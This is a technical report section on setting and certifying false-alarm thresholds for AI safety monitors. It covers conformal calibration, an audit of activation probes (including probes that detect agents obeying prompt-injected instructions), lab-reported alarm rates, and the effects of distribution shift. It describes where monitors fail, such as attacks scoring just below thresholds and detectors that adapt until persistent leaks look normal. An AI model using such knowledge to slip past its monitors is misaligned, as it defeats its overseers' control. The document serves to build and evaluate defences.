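The coarse scales account for both language models' results, because with so few possible thresholds, a change in the mail has either no effect or a large one. GPT-4o's threshold appears to have moved down one step when it was calibrated on SpamAssassin, which allowed the lower threshold because only about 0.8% of its legitimate mail reached it. On Enron, 1.7% of mail reached that threshold. Claude's false alarm rate on each source was the same whichever source supplied the calibration emails, which suggests that its threshold didn't move.

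The detection rates also call for caution because the models may partly have recognized which collection an email came from instead of the attack. A simple classifier based on word frequencies could identify the collection 97.7% of the time. In addition, 71.3% of the malicious emails were ordinary spam, not phishing.

### Four monitors that read activations

Gao tested probes in four settings. Each has its own event to predict, and the absence of that event counts as benign:

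- High-stakes requests: whether a user's message concerns a situation with serious consequences. Each message is one unit.
- Refusals: whether the model Llama 3.2 3B will refuse a request, judged before it writes its first word. Each request is one unit.
- Planted instructions: whether an agent running on the model Qwen2.5-7B will carry out an attacker's instruction hidden in a tool's output. The tasks come from the AgentDojo benchmark, and ten attempts at the same case make one unit.
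- Failed web tasks: whether a web agent will fail at a task in customer-management software. The tasks come from ST-WebAgentBench, and all versions of the same task make one unit.

For each monitor, Gao asks whether there are enough independent benign units to certify any threshold, whether the monitor detects anything at that threshold, and whether the false alarm rate carries over from the calibration data to the test data. Separating these questions is useful because each failure has a different remedy. More benign examples can solve the first problem but not the second, which needs a better scorer. The third needs calibration data that match deployment more closely.

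Thresholds came from the high-confidence rule described earlier, at 95% confidence. The table shows the results for the main probe in each setting. The certified limit is the highest false alarm rate consistent with the calibration data, given that confidence level.

| Setting | Benign calibration units | Budget | Threshold | Certified limit | False alarms on test | Detection on test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
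| High-stakes requests | 69 | 5% | highest | 4.2% | 1.0% | 50.0% |
| High-stakes requests | 69 | 10% | 3rd highest | 8.8% | 2.0% | 64.6% |
| Refusals | 372 | 5% | 12th highest | 4.8% | 1.8% | 71.9% |
| Refusals | 372 | 10% | 28th highest | 9.9% | 8.7% | 77.8% |
| Planted instructions | 100 | 5% | 2nd highest | 4.7% | 0.0% | 5.3% |
| Planted instructions | 100 | 10% | 5th highest | 8.9% | 18.7% | 52.6% |
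| Failed web tasks | 23 | 5% or 10% | none | none | abstained | abstained |

### Too few units to certify a threshold

The web agent's monitor abstained because its 23 benign units were too few even for a 10% false alarm budget. Its probe had an AUROC of 0.87 and no observed false alarms, so someone who saw only those two results might have considered it ready to use.

The shortage is easy to miss because the test set alone contained 2,237 scored moments from 173 runs. These came from a small number of task templates, only 28 of which had benign runs.

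### Certified thresholds that detect little

At a 5% false-alarm budget, the main probe caught two of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed an attacker's planted instructions. The probe described earlier, which had an AUROC of 0.92 but caught none of these cases, was a variant that averaged activations over the whole request. It caught four at a 10% budget.

The contrast between 0.92 and zero is somewhat misleading because the AUROC is measured on individual attempts, while detection is measured on whole cases, using each case's highest score. Gao leaves this variant out of a chart of AUROC against detection for that reason. The main probe's AUROC was 0.80 when measured on whole cases, so some of the apparent drop may come from the change of unit rather than the strict budget.

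The probes did better in the first two settings. At a 5% budget, adding the probe to a text-only monitor raised detection of high-stakes requests by 26 percentage points (95% interval 15 to 43) and detection of refusals by 11 points (95% interval 8 to 14). The combined monitors still fell short of Gao's pass mark of 80% detection. For planted instructions, adding the probe at the same budget reduced the number of detected cases from two to one.

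Gao also trained the refusal probe for low false alarm rates. This lowered its AUROC from 0.934 to 0.918, but at a 10% budget detection rose from 77.8% to 81.1% and false alarms fell from 8.7% to 6.7%. Choosing the probe with the higher AUROC would therefore have meant using the worse monitor for that budget. The experiment was exploratory because the test results were already known. A similar attempt at a 5% budget reduced detection from 71.9% to 57.4%.

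### A certified limit that failed on the test data

The most worrying result came from the test on planted instructions with a 10% false alarm budget. The threshold was the fifth-highest of 100 benign calibration scores, which limits the false alarm rate to 8.9% with 95% confidence. But on the test data, the monitor flagged 14 of 75 benign cases, or 18.7%.

The beta-binomial distribution from the previous section allows for chance in both the calibration set and the test set, so it can show how likely this result was by chance. If all the cases are independent and come from the same distribution, the expected number of false alarms among 75 new cases is 75 × 5/101, or 3.7. Gao calculates that the probability of 14 or more is 0.17%. The chance that at least one of the table's six certified thresholds would do this badly is still only about 1%.

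Gao concludes that the calibration and test cases did not follow the same distribution. Another possible explanation is that the cases weren't independent. AgentDojo combines ordinary user tasks with attackers' instructions, so several cases can share a user task. Gao kept the user tasks in the calibration and test sets separate but counted every case as an independent example. Cases that share a user task may tend to get similar scores, as repeated attempts at one task can. If so, the 8.9% limit and the 1-in-570 probability are both too low.

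The result also depends on counting ten attempts as one unit. With one attempt per case and new thresholds, the text-based monitor flagged 3 of 34 benign cases at a 10% false-alarm budget, and the monitor that combined text and activations flagged 4 of 34. With ten attempts, both flagged 15 of 75. The single-attempt results are close to the budget, but 34 cases are too few to show that the monitors stay within it.

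A monitor can also meet its false alarm budget overall but exceed it on one kind of task. At a 5% budget, the text-based monitor raised two false alarms, both on tasks in the messaging program Slack. Its false alarm rate was 14.3% on those tasks and 2.7% overall.

Gao found that an early version of the software raised an alarm when a score equaled the threshold, the same kind of coding error that may have affected the email study. Correcting it changed none of the results, because no test score exactly equaled a threshold.

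### What limits the audit

The four settings aren't a random sample of monitors, so they can't show how often certified thresholds fail in practice. Gao had seen earlier results for the first two benchmarks when planning the analysis. In the refusal data, 207 of the 969 test requests also appeared in the training data. Leaving them out made little difference. Without them, the probe detected 70.6% of refusals with a false alarm rate of 1.8% at the 5% budget.

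The two agent studies followed plans fixed in advance, but both used one layer of one small model, and all the planted instructions used the same type of attack. Besides the shortfall of harmful cases noted earlier, the web study had only 28 benign test templates, one short of its own minimum. Gao didn't measure the cost of reviewing or blocking, so the audit doesn't show whether any of the monitors would be worth running.

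### False alarm rates that AI laboratories report

AI laboratories published several figures in 2025 and 2026 on how often their monitors raise alarms, but the figures measure different things. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's system for stopping requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic also tested its coding-agent monitor on employees' work. At Google, Kramár and colleagues tested probes for cyber misuse. SecurityBrief New Zealand reported on a monitor that OpenAI runs on its internal coding agents.

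| Source | Reported figure | Sample size | Interval | Unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cunningham and colleagues | 0.05% of traffic flagged | one month, no count | none | query |
| Anthropic | 0.4% false alarms | 10,000 | none | tool call |
| Kramár and colleagues | 0.7% to 11.5% false alarms, by type of prompt | in an appendix | omitted from the results table | prompt |
| SecurityBrief New Zealand | about 1,000 moderate alerts | tens of millions | none | agent run |

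Cunningham and colleagues measured their 0.05% figure in December 2025 on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, in a shadow deployment, where a system scores traffic without acting on it. They don't say how many of the flagged queries were harmless, but this matters little for an upper limit, because if almost all queries are benign, the false alarm rate can't be much higher than the share flagged. The missing total number of queries may not matter much either. With a million independent queries, the 95% interval would be roughly 0.046% to 0.054%. But queries from the same user are not independent, and a user who sends 1,000 queries has far more than a 0.05% chance of at least one false alarm.

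The same study has some evidence on whether a threshold carries over to real traffic. The researchers set the thresholds of two earlier systems to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. On production traffic, those systems refused 0.073% and 0.038%. Nothing guaranteed that these rates would be below the target, and another public collection might have been less representative of that traffic.

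Cunningham and colleagues compare their 0.05% with the 0.38% reported for the original system in 2025. Their own table shows a smaller improvement, from 0.073% for their version of the previous generation to 0.05%. Anthropic had described the original system's effect on refusals as not statistically significant. That result is hard to interpret without a sample size, because a small test can fail to detect a large increase.

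The coding-agent figures include sample sizes, so readers can calculate the missing confidence intervals. A false alarm rate of 0.4% on 10,000 tool calls means about 40 blocked calls, which gives a 95% interval of 0.29% to 0.54% if the calls are independent. Calls from the same session probably aren't independent, so the real uncertainty is larger. The monitor missed nine of 52 dangerous actions (17%), with a 95% interval of about 8% to 30%. The first stage's miss rate of 6.6% doesn't match any whole number of misses out of 52, so Anthropic may have averaged several scorings.

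A small false alarm rate per tool call can add up to a much larger rate per session. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the monitor blocked 937 of 1,053 dangerous commands, while human testers caught 143. It gives no new false alarm rate, but it reports that about 10% of sessions at one customer, the payroll company Gusto, include a blocked action, whether the block was correct or mistaken. At a false alarm rate of 0.4% per call, a session with 26 independent calls would have about a 10% chance of a mistaken block. Without knowing how long Gusto's sessions are, we can't tell whether most of its blocks were mistakes.

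The choice of benign cases can affect the false alarm rate even more than the choice of unit. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected flagged 0.7% of ordinary coding prompts, but 6.7% of harmless cybersecurity questions and 11.5% of harmless conversations that resembled a gradual attack. The last two rates match 10 false alarms among 149 prompts and 7 among 61 conversations. If those are the counts, the 95% interval for the conversations is about 5% to 22%. The researchers chose the threshold to minimize a weighted sum of errors, in which false alarms on ordinary traffic counted 25 times as much as those on the difficult benign prompts. The main text has no false alarm rate for the probes Google runs in production.

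*Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* (besthub.dev) describes an outside stress test in which the coding-agent monitor blocked 22 of 111 benign actions (19.8%), compared with 0.4% in Anthropic's own test. The stress test used 128 scenarios that varied how specific, far-reaching and risky the request was, and a language model labeled the actions, with some human checking. Anthropic's sample came from its employees' everyday work. A company whose customers often give vague instructions about shared servers might see a rate between the two.

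OpenAI's figures come closest to a false alarm rate for whole agent runs. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that about 1,000 conversations triggered moderate alerts in five months, out of tens of millions of runs. That is fewer than one run in 10,000. Many of these alerts were correct because they came from deliberate tests, so the alert rate is only an upper limit on the false alarm rate at that severity. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) mentions several automated monitors that guard its public agent against planted instructions, but the passage describing them gives no error rates.

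## How distribution shift weakens the guarantee

Distribution shift is any difference between the benign behavior in the calibration set and the benign behavior the monitor scores later. A company that sets its threshold in March and still uses it in October is assuming that benign runs score similarly in both months. A shift can push the false alarm rate above α, but a looser limit still holds if the shift is small by a suitable measure.

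### What moves the scores

Ordinary events are enough to cause a shift:

- A new model version may try more commands per task, which gives each benign run more chances to contain a suspicious-looking step and raises its highest score.
- New prompts or tools add new kinds of action, such as bank transfers, which a language-model judge will probably rate higher than file edits.
- New users bring new work, and a security firm that signs up will add a cluster of high benign scores from legitimate work on exploits.
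- Calibration runs that were easy to confirm as benign tend to have low scores, so the threshold comes out too low.
- Staged test scenarios are often shorter and tidier than real tasks, which also lowers the threshold, while scenarios written to look suspicious raise it and cost detections.

Selective confirmation weakens the guarantee from the first day. If reviewers leave 5% of benign runs out of the calibration set because they are too hard to judge, and all of these score above the threshold, a 1% budget produces a false alarm rate of 5% + 0.95 × 1%, or 5.95%. Bista and colleagues try to limit this bias by matching the calibration set to later traffic on known features, such as the share of emails with full headers. Matching can't correct for unrecorded features, such as how hard a case was to judge.

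Updating a model can make probes trained on the earlier version less reliable. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained probes on two open models, froze the probes, and retested them after updating the models. The 2,520 comparisons covered four kinds of monitor and twelve kinds of update. Quantization, which stores a model's weights less precisely to save memory, lowered a probe's AUROC by 0.05 or more in only 1.9% of cases. Fine-tuning with a small set of added weights did so in 43% of cases, and in 54% when the underlying model was also quantized. Across all updates, drops this large were most common in probes for personal data, occurring in 57% of cases.

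Duan measured how well the probes ranked cases, not how often an old threshold would raise false alarms. If an update adds 5 points to every score, the AUROC doesn't change, but benign runs that previously scored between 75 and 80 now exceed a threshold of 80. If 4% of benign runs were in that range, the false alarm rate rises from 1% to 5%. An operator therefore needs to recalibrate even after an update that leaves the ranking intact. The operator also needs to recalibrate after using Duan's repair method, which realigns the new activations with the old ones and restored all 111 probes that needed repair in one set of tests.

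### The additive bound

Let P be the distribution of benign scores at calibration and Q their distribution in deployment. The total variation distance between them, written ε, is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q assign to the same set of scores:

ε = max over sets A of |P(S in A) − Q(S in A)|.

The total variation distance between two score distributions is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they have no scores in common. It is also the smallest share of runs whose scores would have to change to turn one distribution into the other.

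The scores above a threshold t are one such set, so

Q(S > t) ≤ P(S > t) + ε.

If new runs are independent of the calibration runs, the false alarm rate averaged over calibration sets is at most α + ε, the bound that Bista and colleagues state for their email system. The inequality also holds for each threshold separately, so a high-confidence guarantee of α becomes a guarantee of α + ε with the same confidence.

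With a 1% budget, a shift that moves 2% of benign runs from below the threshold to above it can triple the false alarm rate, from 1% to 3%. The company's reviewers would then face 1,500 false alarms a day instead of 500, even though the other 98% of benign runs score exactly as before.

Small changes at each step can add up to a shift of this size. If a run has 20 independent steps and an update moves the score distribution of each step by 0.1 percentage points, the distribution of the run's highest score can move by up to 2 points.

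The distance doesn't indicate the direction of the change. *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2022) points out that, without further assumptions, no one can tell in advance whether a shift will make errors more or less common. A drop in false alarms isn't necessarily an improvement, because harmful runs may be scoring lower too, in which case the monitor could miss more of them.

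Barber and colleagues also cover calibration runs that come from different distributions, such as runs the company collected over months of gradual change. If the runs are independent, the false alarm rate exceeds α by at most twice the average distance between a calibration run's distribution and the new run's. This limit can be small even when the data are plainly not exchangeable. For example, if benign scores are slightly higher on alternate days, a long enough record will almost certainly reveal the pattern. But swapping any one calibration run with the new run hardly changes the joint distribution, so the false alarm rate can exceed α only slightly.

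### Why only the scores matter

The monitor raises alarms based only on the score, so a change in behavior that doesn't change the distribution of scores can't affect the false alarm rate. Suppose all the company's customers switch from Python to Rust. The old and new runs would have no code in common, and the distance between the two distributions of runs would be 1. If the scorer gives both sets of runs the same distribution of scores, ε is still 0 and the guarantee still holds. As Barber and colleagues explain, the distance between two distributions of scores can't exceed the distance between the corresponding distributions of runs, and it is often much smaller.

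Even the distance ε includes changes that don't affect the false alarm rate, such as a reshuffling of scores below the threshold. *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift* (2026) defines the error at a given budget as the gap between the two cumulative score distributions at the threshold, which equals the change in the false alarm rate.

Some published bounds limit only the average of this gap over all budgets from 0% to 100%. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) derives one from the average distance the scores must move to turn one distribution into the other. Bounding the average does little to limit the gap at a 1% budget. For example, a gap of 2 points at every budget up to 3% and zero at all others would average only 0.06 points.

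### The multiplicative bound

A different measure of shift compares probabilities by their ratio. Suppose no benign case is more than B times as likely in deployment as in calibration. Then no set of scores is either, so

Q(S > t) ≤ B × P(S > t),

and the false alarm rate is at most Bα.

| Budget α | Limit if ε is 2 points | Limit if B is 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 7% | 15% |
| 1% | 3% | 3% |
| 0.1% | 2.1% | 0.3% |

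At a budget of 0.1%, a shift of two percentage points allows 21 times the intended false alarms, while a ratio of 3 allows three times as many. An operator who knows B can correct for it by calibrating at α/B. For a 1% budget and a B of 3, this raises the minimum number of calibration examples for the average guarantee from 99 to 299. The operator can't correct for an ε of two percentage points at either budget, because that would require calibrating at a budget below zero.

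Surplus and missing calibration data also have very different effects on the ratio. Suppose 20% of the calibration runs came from a product that the company has since discontinued. Runs from the remaining products make up 80% of the calibration set and all of the later traffic, so they are 1/0.8 = 1.25 times as likely in the later traffic as in the calibration set. With a 1% budget, the false alarm rate is at most 1.25%, whereas the additive bound would allow 21%. Barber and colleagues prove the same limit, α/(1 − ε), for calibration data in which a share ε is arbitrarily corrupted.

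Suppose instead that a new product supplies 2% of the traffic and none of the calibration runs. If its runs have scores that never occurred before, no finite B exists, and only the additive limit of 3% remains. Including too many kinds of benign behavior in the calibration set is therefore much safer for the false alarm rate than leaving one out, though it may raise the threshold and reduce detections.

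The two bounds can be combined. If 0.5% of benign runs come from a new product, and the rest are at most twice as likely as they were in calibration, a 1% budget gives a false alarm rate of at most 0.5% + 0.995 × 2%, or about 2.5%.

### Whether anyone can know ε or B

A small sample can't establish that ε is small. Suppose the company has 100 calibration runs and 100 confirmed benign runs from the current month, and the two sets of scores look identical. At 95% confidence, the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz–Massart inequality rules out only increases of more than about 27 percentage points in the share of benign runs above some threshold. Reducing that margin to one point takes about 74,000 runs in each set. The full distance ε is even harder to bound, because two distributions of finely graded scores can interleave so closely that no realistic sample would show the difference.

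An operator with that many confirmed benign runs from deployment doesn't need ε. It can count how many exceed the old threshold, or recalibrate on them. If none of 299 independent runs triggers an alarm, the company can be 95% confident that its current false alarm rate is at most 1%, regardless of what has changed since March.

The ratio B depends on rare scores, which small samples usually miss. A calibration set of 100 runs has about a 90% chance of missing a range of scores that contains one benign run in 1,000. If 5% of benign runs in deployment fall in that range, B is at least 50, but a calibration set that missed the range would give no sign of it. *Weight Clipping for Robust Conformal Inference under Unbounded Covariate Shifts* (2026) identifies the same weakness in methods that estimate the ratio from data. Their estimates are inaccurate where deployment has many examples and calibration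 has few or none.

B is easier to find if the shift is only a change in the mix of known tasks. Suppose web-browsing tasks have grown from 10% to 30% of benign runs, while the share of every other type has fallen. Nearly all the company's runs are benign, so it can read these shares from its logs and conclude that B is 3. But this assumes that benign browsing runs score as they did in March, which the company can't confirm from task counts.

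If an operator can't establish ε or B, the bounds are conditional. The company could promise that at most 1% of benign runs will trigger alarms if they resemble those from March, and at most 3% if no more than 2% of them have changed. It can't promise anything for arbitrary new traffic because, as Barber and colleagues note, no method can guarantee its error rate on a new case from a distribution unlike the calibration data without further assumptions.

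The bounds can also be used in reverse, to estimate how large a shift would explain a false alarm rate above the certified limit. In the AgentDojo test, the certified limit was 8.9% and the observed rate was 18.7%, so explaining the gap would take an ε of about 10 points or a B of about 2. Gao warns that a low observed rate doesn't prove exchangeability, because two changes in opposite directions may have canceled out.

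### Groups hidden by the average

A false alarm rate can stay within budget overall and still be very high for some users. Suppose a tenth of the company's benign runs involve passwords and access keys, half of those trigger alarms, and no other benign runs do. The overall rate is 0.1 × 50% = 5%, which exactly meets the 5% budget. In general, a group that makes up a share w of benign traffic can have a false alarm rate as high as α/w. With a 1% budget, a customer who supplies 1% of the traffic could have every benign run flagged.

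Vovk notes that if a predictor is wrong for 10% of men and 0% of women, both groups could object to calling its error rate 5%. The email experiment described earlier had a milder version of this problem. When Vovk calibrated all messages together with a 5% target, the error rate averaged 3.6% for legitimate mail and 9.1% for spam. It also averaged 6.7% for messages with few dollar signs and 2.9% for those with many. Calibrating legitimate mail and spam separately brought both rates to about 5.1%.

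Uneven false alarm rates across types of run also make the overall rate sensitive to distribution shift. If the password runs grow from 10% to 30% of benign traffic, the company's overall false alarm rate rises from 5% to 15%, even though the distribution of scores within each type of run stays the same. This is the highest rate the multiplicative bound allows when B is 3.

### Calibrating within each group

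The remedy is to compute each new run's p-value with the usual formula, but count only calibration runs from its own group. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that the false alarm rate is then at most α in every group, because exchangeable runs stay exchangeable when the operator keeps only those from one group. The operator must define the groups without looking at the calibration scores, and must be able to tell which group a new run belongs to.

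This also protects against changes in the mix of groups. If each group's false alarm rate is at most α, any weighted average of those rates is too, so the company no longer has to know how much browsing has grown. Each group's score distribution still has to stay the same.

Each group needs at least 99 benign runs of its own to limit false alarms to 1%. With fewer than 99, the monitor never raises an alarm in that group. Dividing the traffic by ten customers, six task types and five programming languages creates 300 groups, which together need at least 29,700 runs. If one group makes up 1% of benign traffic, a random sample would have to contain about 9,900 runs to include 99 from that group, so it is more efficient to collect runs from rare groups on purpose. Gao reported false alarm rates for separate groups of agent tasks but didn't set separate thresholds, because several groups had too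 few cases.

Vovk suggests keeping a typical group above about 100 examples. That is only just enough to set a threshold at a 1% false alarm budget. With 99 independent examples per group, about one group in twenty will have a true false alarm rate of 3% or more.

Groups with equal false alarm rates can still have different detection rates. To cut the false alarm rate on password runs from 50% to 5%, the company has to raise the threshold for those runs, perhaps so far that the monitor misses most password leaks. If the scores of benign and harmful runs overlap that much, the company needs a better scorer for this group.

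An operator who can't name the groups in advance can calibrate more strictly for everyone. If the overall false alarm rate is at most αw, the rate is at most α in any group that makes up at least a share w of benign traffic. To limit the rate to 5% in every group that makes up at least 10% of benign traffic, the operator would calibrate at 0.5%. This takes only 199 examples but lowers detection for all groups. Angelopoulos and colleagues show for prediction intervals that when inputs never repeat exactly, no method can protect every group of a given size much more efficiently without further assumptions about the data.

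### Why no guarantee covers every individual input

The strongest guarantee would treat every input as its own group, so that the monitor raises an alarm on any given benign input with probability at most α. Vovk and Angelopoulos et al. prove that no useful method can achieve this for all distributions when inputs are so varied that none is likely to recur.

The argument applies to a monitor that must keep its false alarm rate at or below α on every input. Let x be any input the monitor has never seen. If x is benign but so rare that it almost certainly won't appear in the calibration data, the guarantee still applies, so the monitor can flag x with probability at most α over the draw of the calibration set. If x is harmful instead and nothing else changes, the calibration data look the same, so the monitor still flags x with probability at most α. Since x could be any input, a monitor with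 a 5% limit on every input would catch at most 5% of harmful ones, which is no better than flagging 5% of inputs at random.

Recurring inputs are an exception. If a customer's agent runs the same job every night, with some variation in how it does the job, the company can calibrate on past nights of that job alone. For other inputs, the guarantee depends on a further assumption by the operator, such as that runs with similar content have similar score distributions.

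### When harmful behavior changes

The scores of harmful runs don't affect the false alarm rate. Suppose the company's monitor flags 1% of benign runs and 70% of harmful ones, and attackers then switch to a method that usually scores just below the threshold. Detection might fall to 10%, but the false alarm rate stays at 1% and the guarantee still holds. The company could learn of the change from a missed incident or new tests on harmful runs, but not from its benign calibration data. Bista and colleagues make the same distinction for email, where attacks that change malicious messages reduce detection, while tampering with the calibration set or with legitimate mail threatens the false alarm guarantee.

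A change in the company's policy on what counts as harmful can affect both rates, even though neither depends on how often harm occurs. If the company starts allowing its agent to read customers' access keys, runs that used to count as harmful become benign, and many of them have high scores. The false alarm rate then rises immediately, although the agent, the users and the scorer have not changed.

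## Reweighting, adapting and testing for drift

The most direct remedy for distribution shift is to recalibrate on fresh benign runs, but someone has to confirm that those runs are benign. In the meantime, an operator who knows how the traffic has changed can reweight the old calibration runs. An operator whose reviewers report back every day can adjust the alarm threshold as the reports arrive. A drift test checks for evidence that the old guarantee no longer applies, without changing the threshold.

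### Weighting runs by how common they have become

Suppose, as in the previous section, that web browsing has grown from 10% to 30% of the company's benign runs. The 100 calibration runs include 10 browsing runs and 90 others. Each run's weight w is its likelihood ratio, which is its kind's current share of benign runs divided by its share at calibration. The weight is 0.3/0.1 = 3 for browsing runs and 0.7/0.9, or about 0.78, for the others.

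Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, used such weights to correct prediction intervals. Jin and Candès (2023), in *Model-free selective inference under covariate shift via weighted conformal p-values*, applied them to p-values. With high scores as the suspicious ones, the weighted conformal p-value is

p = (w_new + total weight of calibration runs scoring at least as high) / (w_new + total weight of all calibration runs).

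If all the weights are 1, this is the ordinary conformal p-value. Suppose that one browsing run and one other run in the calibration set score at least as high as a new run:

| New run | Weighted p-value | Ordinary p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Browsing | (3 + 3 + 0.78) / 103 = 6.6% | 3/101 = 3.0% |
| Other | (0.78 + 3 + 0.78) / 100.78 = 4.5% | 3/101 = 3.0% |

With a 5% budget, the ordinary rule flags the new run in both cases. The weighted rule flags it only if it isn't a browsing run, so its threshold depends on the kind of run.

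The earlier counting argument still works, except that the 101 runs are no longer equally likely to be the new one. Each run's probability of being the new one is proportional to its weight, because a kind of run that has become three times as common is three times as likely to appear now. The runs that would count as alarms hold at most a fraction α of the total weight, so the false alarm probability is at most α.

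Reweighting requires the correct weights, up to a common factor. It also requires runs with the same features to have the same score distribution as before, an assumption called covariate shift. A change in the mix of tasks can satisfy this assumption, but a model update that raises the scores of browsing runs violates it, and reweighting by task type can't correct for that. Reweighting also can't make up for a kind of run that is missing from the calibration set.

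### What weighting costs a small calibration set

Unequal weights make a calibration set behave like a smaller one. A common rule of thumb for its effective sample size is

n_eff = (Σw)² / Σw².

In the example, n_eff is 100²/144, or about 69 runs. Tibshirani and colleagues tested the formula on 1,503 measurements of noise from aircraft wings. They aimed for prediction intervals that miss the true value 10% of the time, then skewed the test data toward certain conditions. Ordinary intervals missed 17.8% of the time and weighted ones 9.2%. The weighted results varied more across random splits than the ordinary ones did, and about as much as results from ordinary intervals calibrated on n_eff examples.

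The effective sample size can be too optimistic for small budgets. With 69 equally weighted runs, p-values could go as low as 1/70, or 1.4%. But a browsing run in the example can't get below 3/103, or 2.9%, however high it scores. To flag a browsing run within a 1% budget, the company needs calibration weights that add up to at least 297, which takes about 297 runs instead of the 99 needed with equal weights.

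Calibrating browsing runs separately would take 99 of them, which means collecting about 990 runs in total if browsing runs make up a tenth of the sample. Weighting needs fewer because all the runs share one calibration set. But it limits only the false alarm rate over the whole mix, so browsing runs may still have a much higher rate than the others.

A high-confidence guarantee is harder to get. One method is rejection sampling, in which the operator keeps each calibration run with probability w/B, where w is the run's weight and B is the largest possible weight, and applies the binomial rule to the runs that remain. On average this keeps one run in B, so the company would have about 33 of its 100 runs left, too few for a 5% budget at 95% confidence. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (Pournaderi, 2026) proves that the weighted threshold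 also gives a high-confidence guarantee if the operator sets it at a suitably stricter level. Which method gives the better threshold depends on the weights.

In Pournaderi's example, the weight is about 21 for one group and 0.99 for everything else, which implies that the group grew from about 0.05% of cases to 1%. Any bound that scales with B is as loose as if the calibration set were 21 times smaller, even though the effective sample size is still about 83% of the original.

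### Errors in estimated weights

The company can read the share of browsing runs from its logs, but other changes are harder to measure. Tibshirani and colleagues estimate the weights by training a classifier to tell calibration runs from current ones. If the classifier gives a run probability c of being current, the run's weight is c/(1 − c). The classifier uses only the features of the current runs, so no one has to confirm that each one is benign, provided nearly all of them are.

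Estimated weights worked well on the aircraft data, with a miss rate of 9.0%. But even with only five features, one kind of classifier sometimes gave a case a 100% probability of being current, which made that case's weight infinite. The researchers had to cap the probabilities at 99%. Classifying whole agent transcripts would make such problems more likely. If the shift comes from something simple, such as the mix of customers, Tibshirani and colleagues suggest estimating the ratio for that variable alone.

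Jin and Candès bound the damage from estimation errors. Suppose every estimated weight is within a factor γ of the true one, and the estimates come from separate data. For a single run, their result reduces to

false alarm rate ≤ αγ² / (1 + α(γ² − 1)).

The factor is squared because the weights of the alarm runs may all be too low while the weights of the other runs are all too high. If the weights can be off by a factor of 1.5 in either direction, a 1% budget allows a false alarm rate as high as 2.2%. An operator rarely knows γ, because it depends on the worst error in the weights for any kind of run, including the rarest.

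Weights also affect batch methods. The proof that the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure controls the false discovery rate relies on positive dependence among the p-values, and Jin and Candès show that weighted p-values may not have this property. Their replacement, weighted conformalized selection, restores the finite-sample guarantee by calculating a separate cutoff for each run. In all their experiments, however, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure still kept the false discovery rate within the limit.

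### Fixed weights that favor recent runs

Often the operator knows only that recent runs are more relevant than old ones. Barber and colleagues let the operator choose a weight between 0 and 1 for each calibration run in advance, while the new run has weight 1. The p-value formula is the same, but the weights no longer have to match the shift. If dᵢ is the total variation distance between the score distribution of calibration run i and that of the new run, and the runs are independent, then

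false alarm rate ≤ α + 2 × Σ wᵢdᵢ / (1 + Σ wᵢ).

The added term is the coverage loss, which is small if the runs that differ most have the lowest weights. If nothing has changed, every dᵢ is zero and the limit is exactly α. With likelihood-ratio weighting, by contrast, wrong weights can break the guarantee even when the data are exchangeable.

A common choice is to multiply the weight by a constant ρ for each step back in time. Suppose the company has 1,000 calibration runs collected over several months, and the score distribution moved by 0.001 percentage points from each run to the next. For a 1% budget, the limit on the false alarm rate is 2.0% with equal weights and about 1.4% with ρ = 0.995.

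Reweighting also makes the p-values coarser. The smallest possible p-value in this example rises from 0.1% to 0.5%. With geometric weights, it cannot fall below 1 − ρ however long the record is, so a 1% false alarm budget requires a ρ of more than 0.99. If every calibration run has weight zero, the coverage loss is also zero, but the monitor never raises an alarm.

Barber and colleagues tested the method on electricity use in Australia. Coverage of the ordinary intervals fell far below the 90% target for a long period, while coverage of the weighted intervals stayed close to it. An operator can't calculate the loss of coverage from the theorem, because it depends on the unknown distances.

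*Adaptive Conformal Anomaly Detection with Time Series Foundation Models for Signal Monitoring* (Martinez Gil, O'Donncha and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that learns the weights instead. The detector forecasts a signal, such as a sensor reading, and uses the forecast error as its score. After every ten readings, it adjusts the weights so that recent p-values are spread more evenly between 0 and 1, as they should be when nothing is wrong. The weights must add up to at least 99 so that the detector can work with a 1% budget.

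On seven public collections of signals, with one of three forecasting models, the false positive rate averaged 7.7%, compared with 11.1% for ordinary conformal calibration. The other two models gave similar improvements. These rates don't show how well the detector keeps to a chosen limit on false alarms, because the researchers used the labels to pick the threshold with the best detection score. The false alarm bound comes from Barber and colleagues, whose theorem requires fixed weights and so doesn't cover weights learned from the calibration scores.

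The detector also adapts quickly to anomalies. Martinez Gil and colleagues consider this an advantage because a long fault produces fewer alarms. For an AI monitor it would be a serious flaw, since an agent that leaked data in every run would soon look normal.

### Adjusting the cutoff after each review

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, make no assumption about how the data change. Applied to a monitor, their method flags a benign run t when its p-value is at most α(t), and then updates the cutoff:

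α(t+1) = α(t) + γ(α − error(t)).

Here error(t) is 1 if the benign run triggered an alarm and 0 if it didn't, and γ is now a step size. With α = 1% and γ = 0.005, a false alarm lowers the cutoff by 0.495 percentage points and each benign run without an alarm raises it by 0.005 points, so it takes 99 such runs to reverse one false alarm.

After T benign runs, the observed false alarm rate satisfies

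|observed rate − α| ≤ (max(α(1), 1 − α(1)) + γ) / (γT).

This follows from adding up the updates. The total change in the cutoff is γ times the difference between αT and the number of false alarms. The cutoff can't drift far outside the range from 0 to 1, because at 0 the monitor stops raising alarms and the cutoff rises, while at 1 it flags everything and the cutoff falls. The difference is therefore bounded. The argument holds for any sequence of runs, even one an attacker chooses, so researchers have also tested online methods on adversarial prompts.

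With a starting cutoff of 1%, the formula gives 199/T, which falls to half a percentage point after 39,800 benign runs. Most of that margin allows for too few false alarms, since the same sum shows that their number can exceed 1% of T by at most three.

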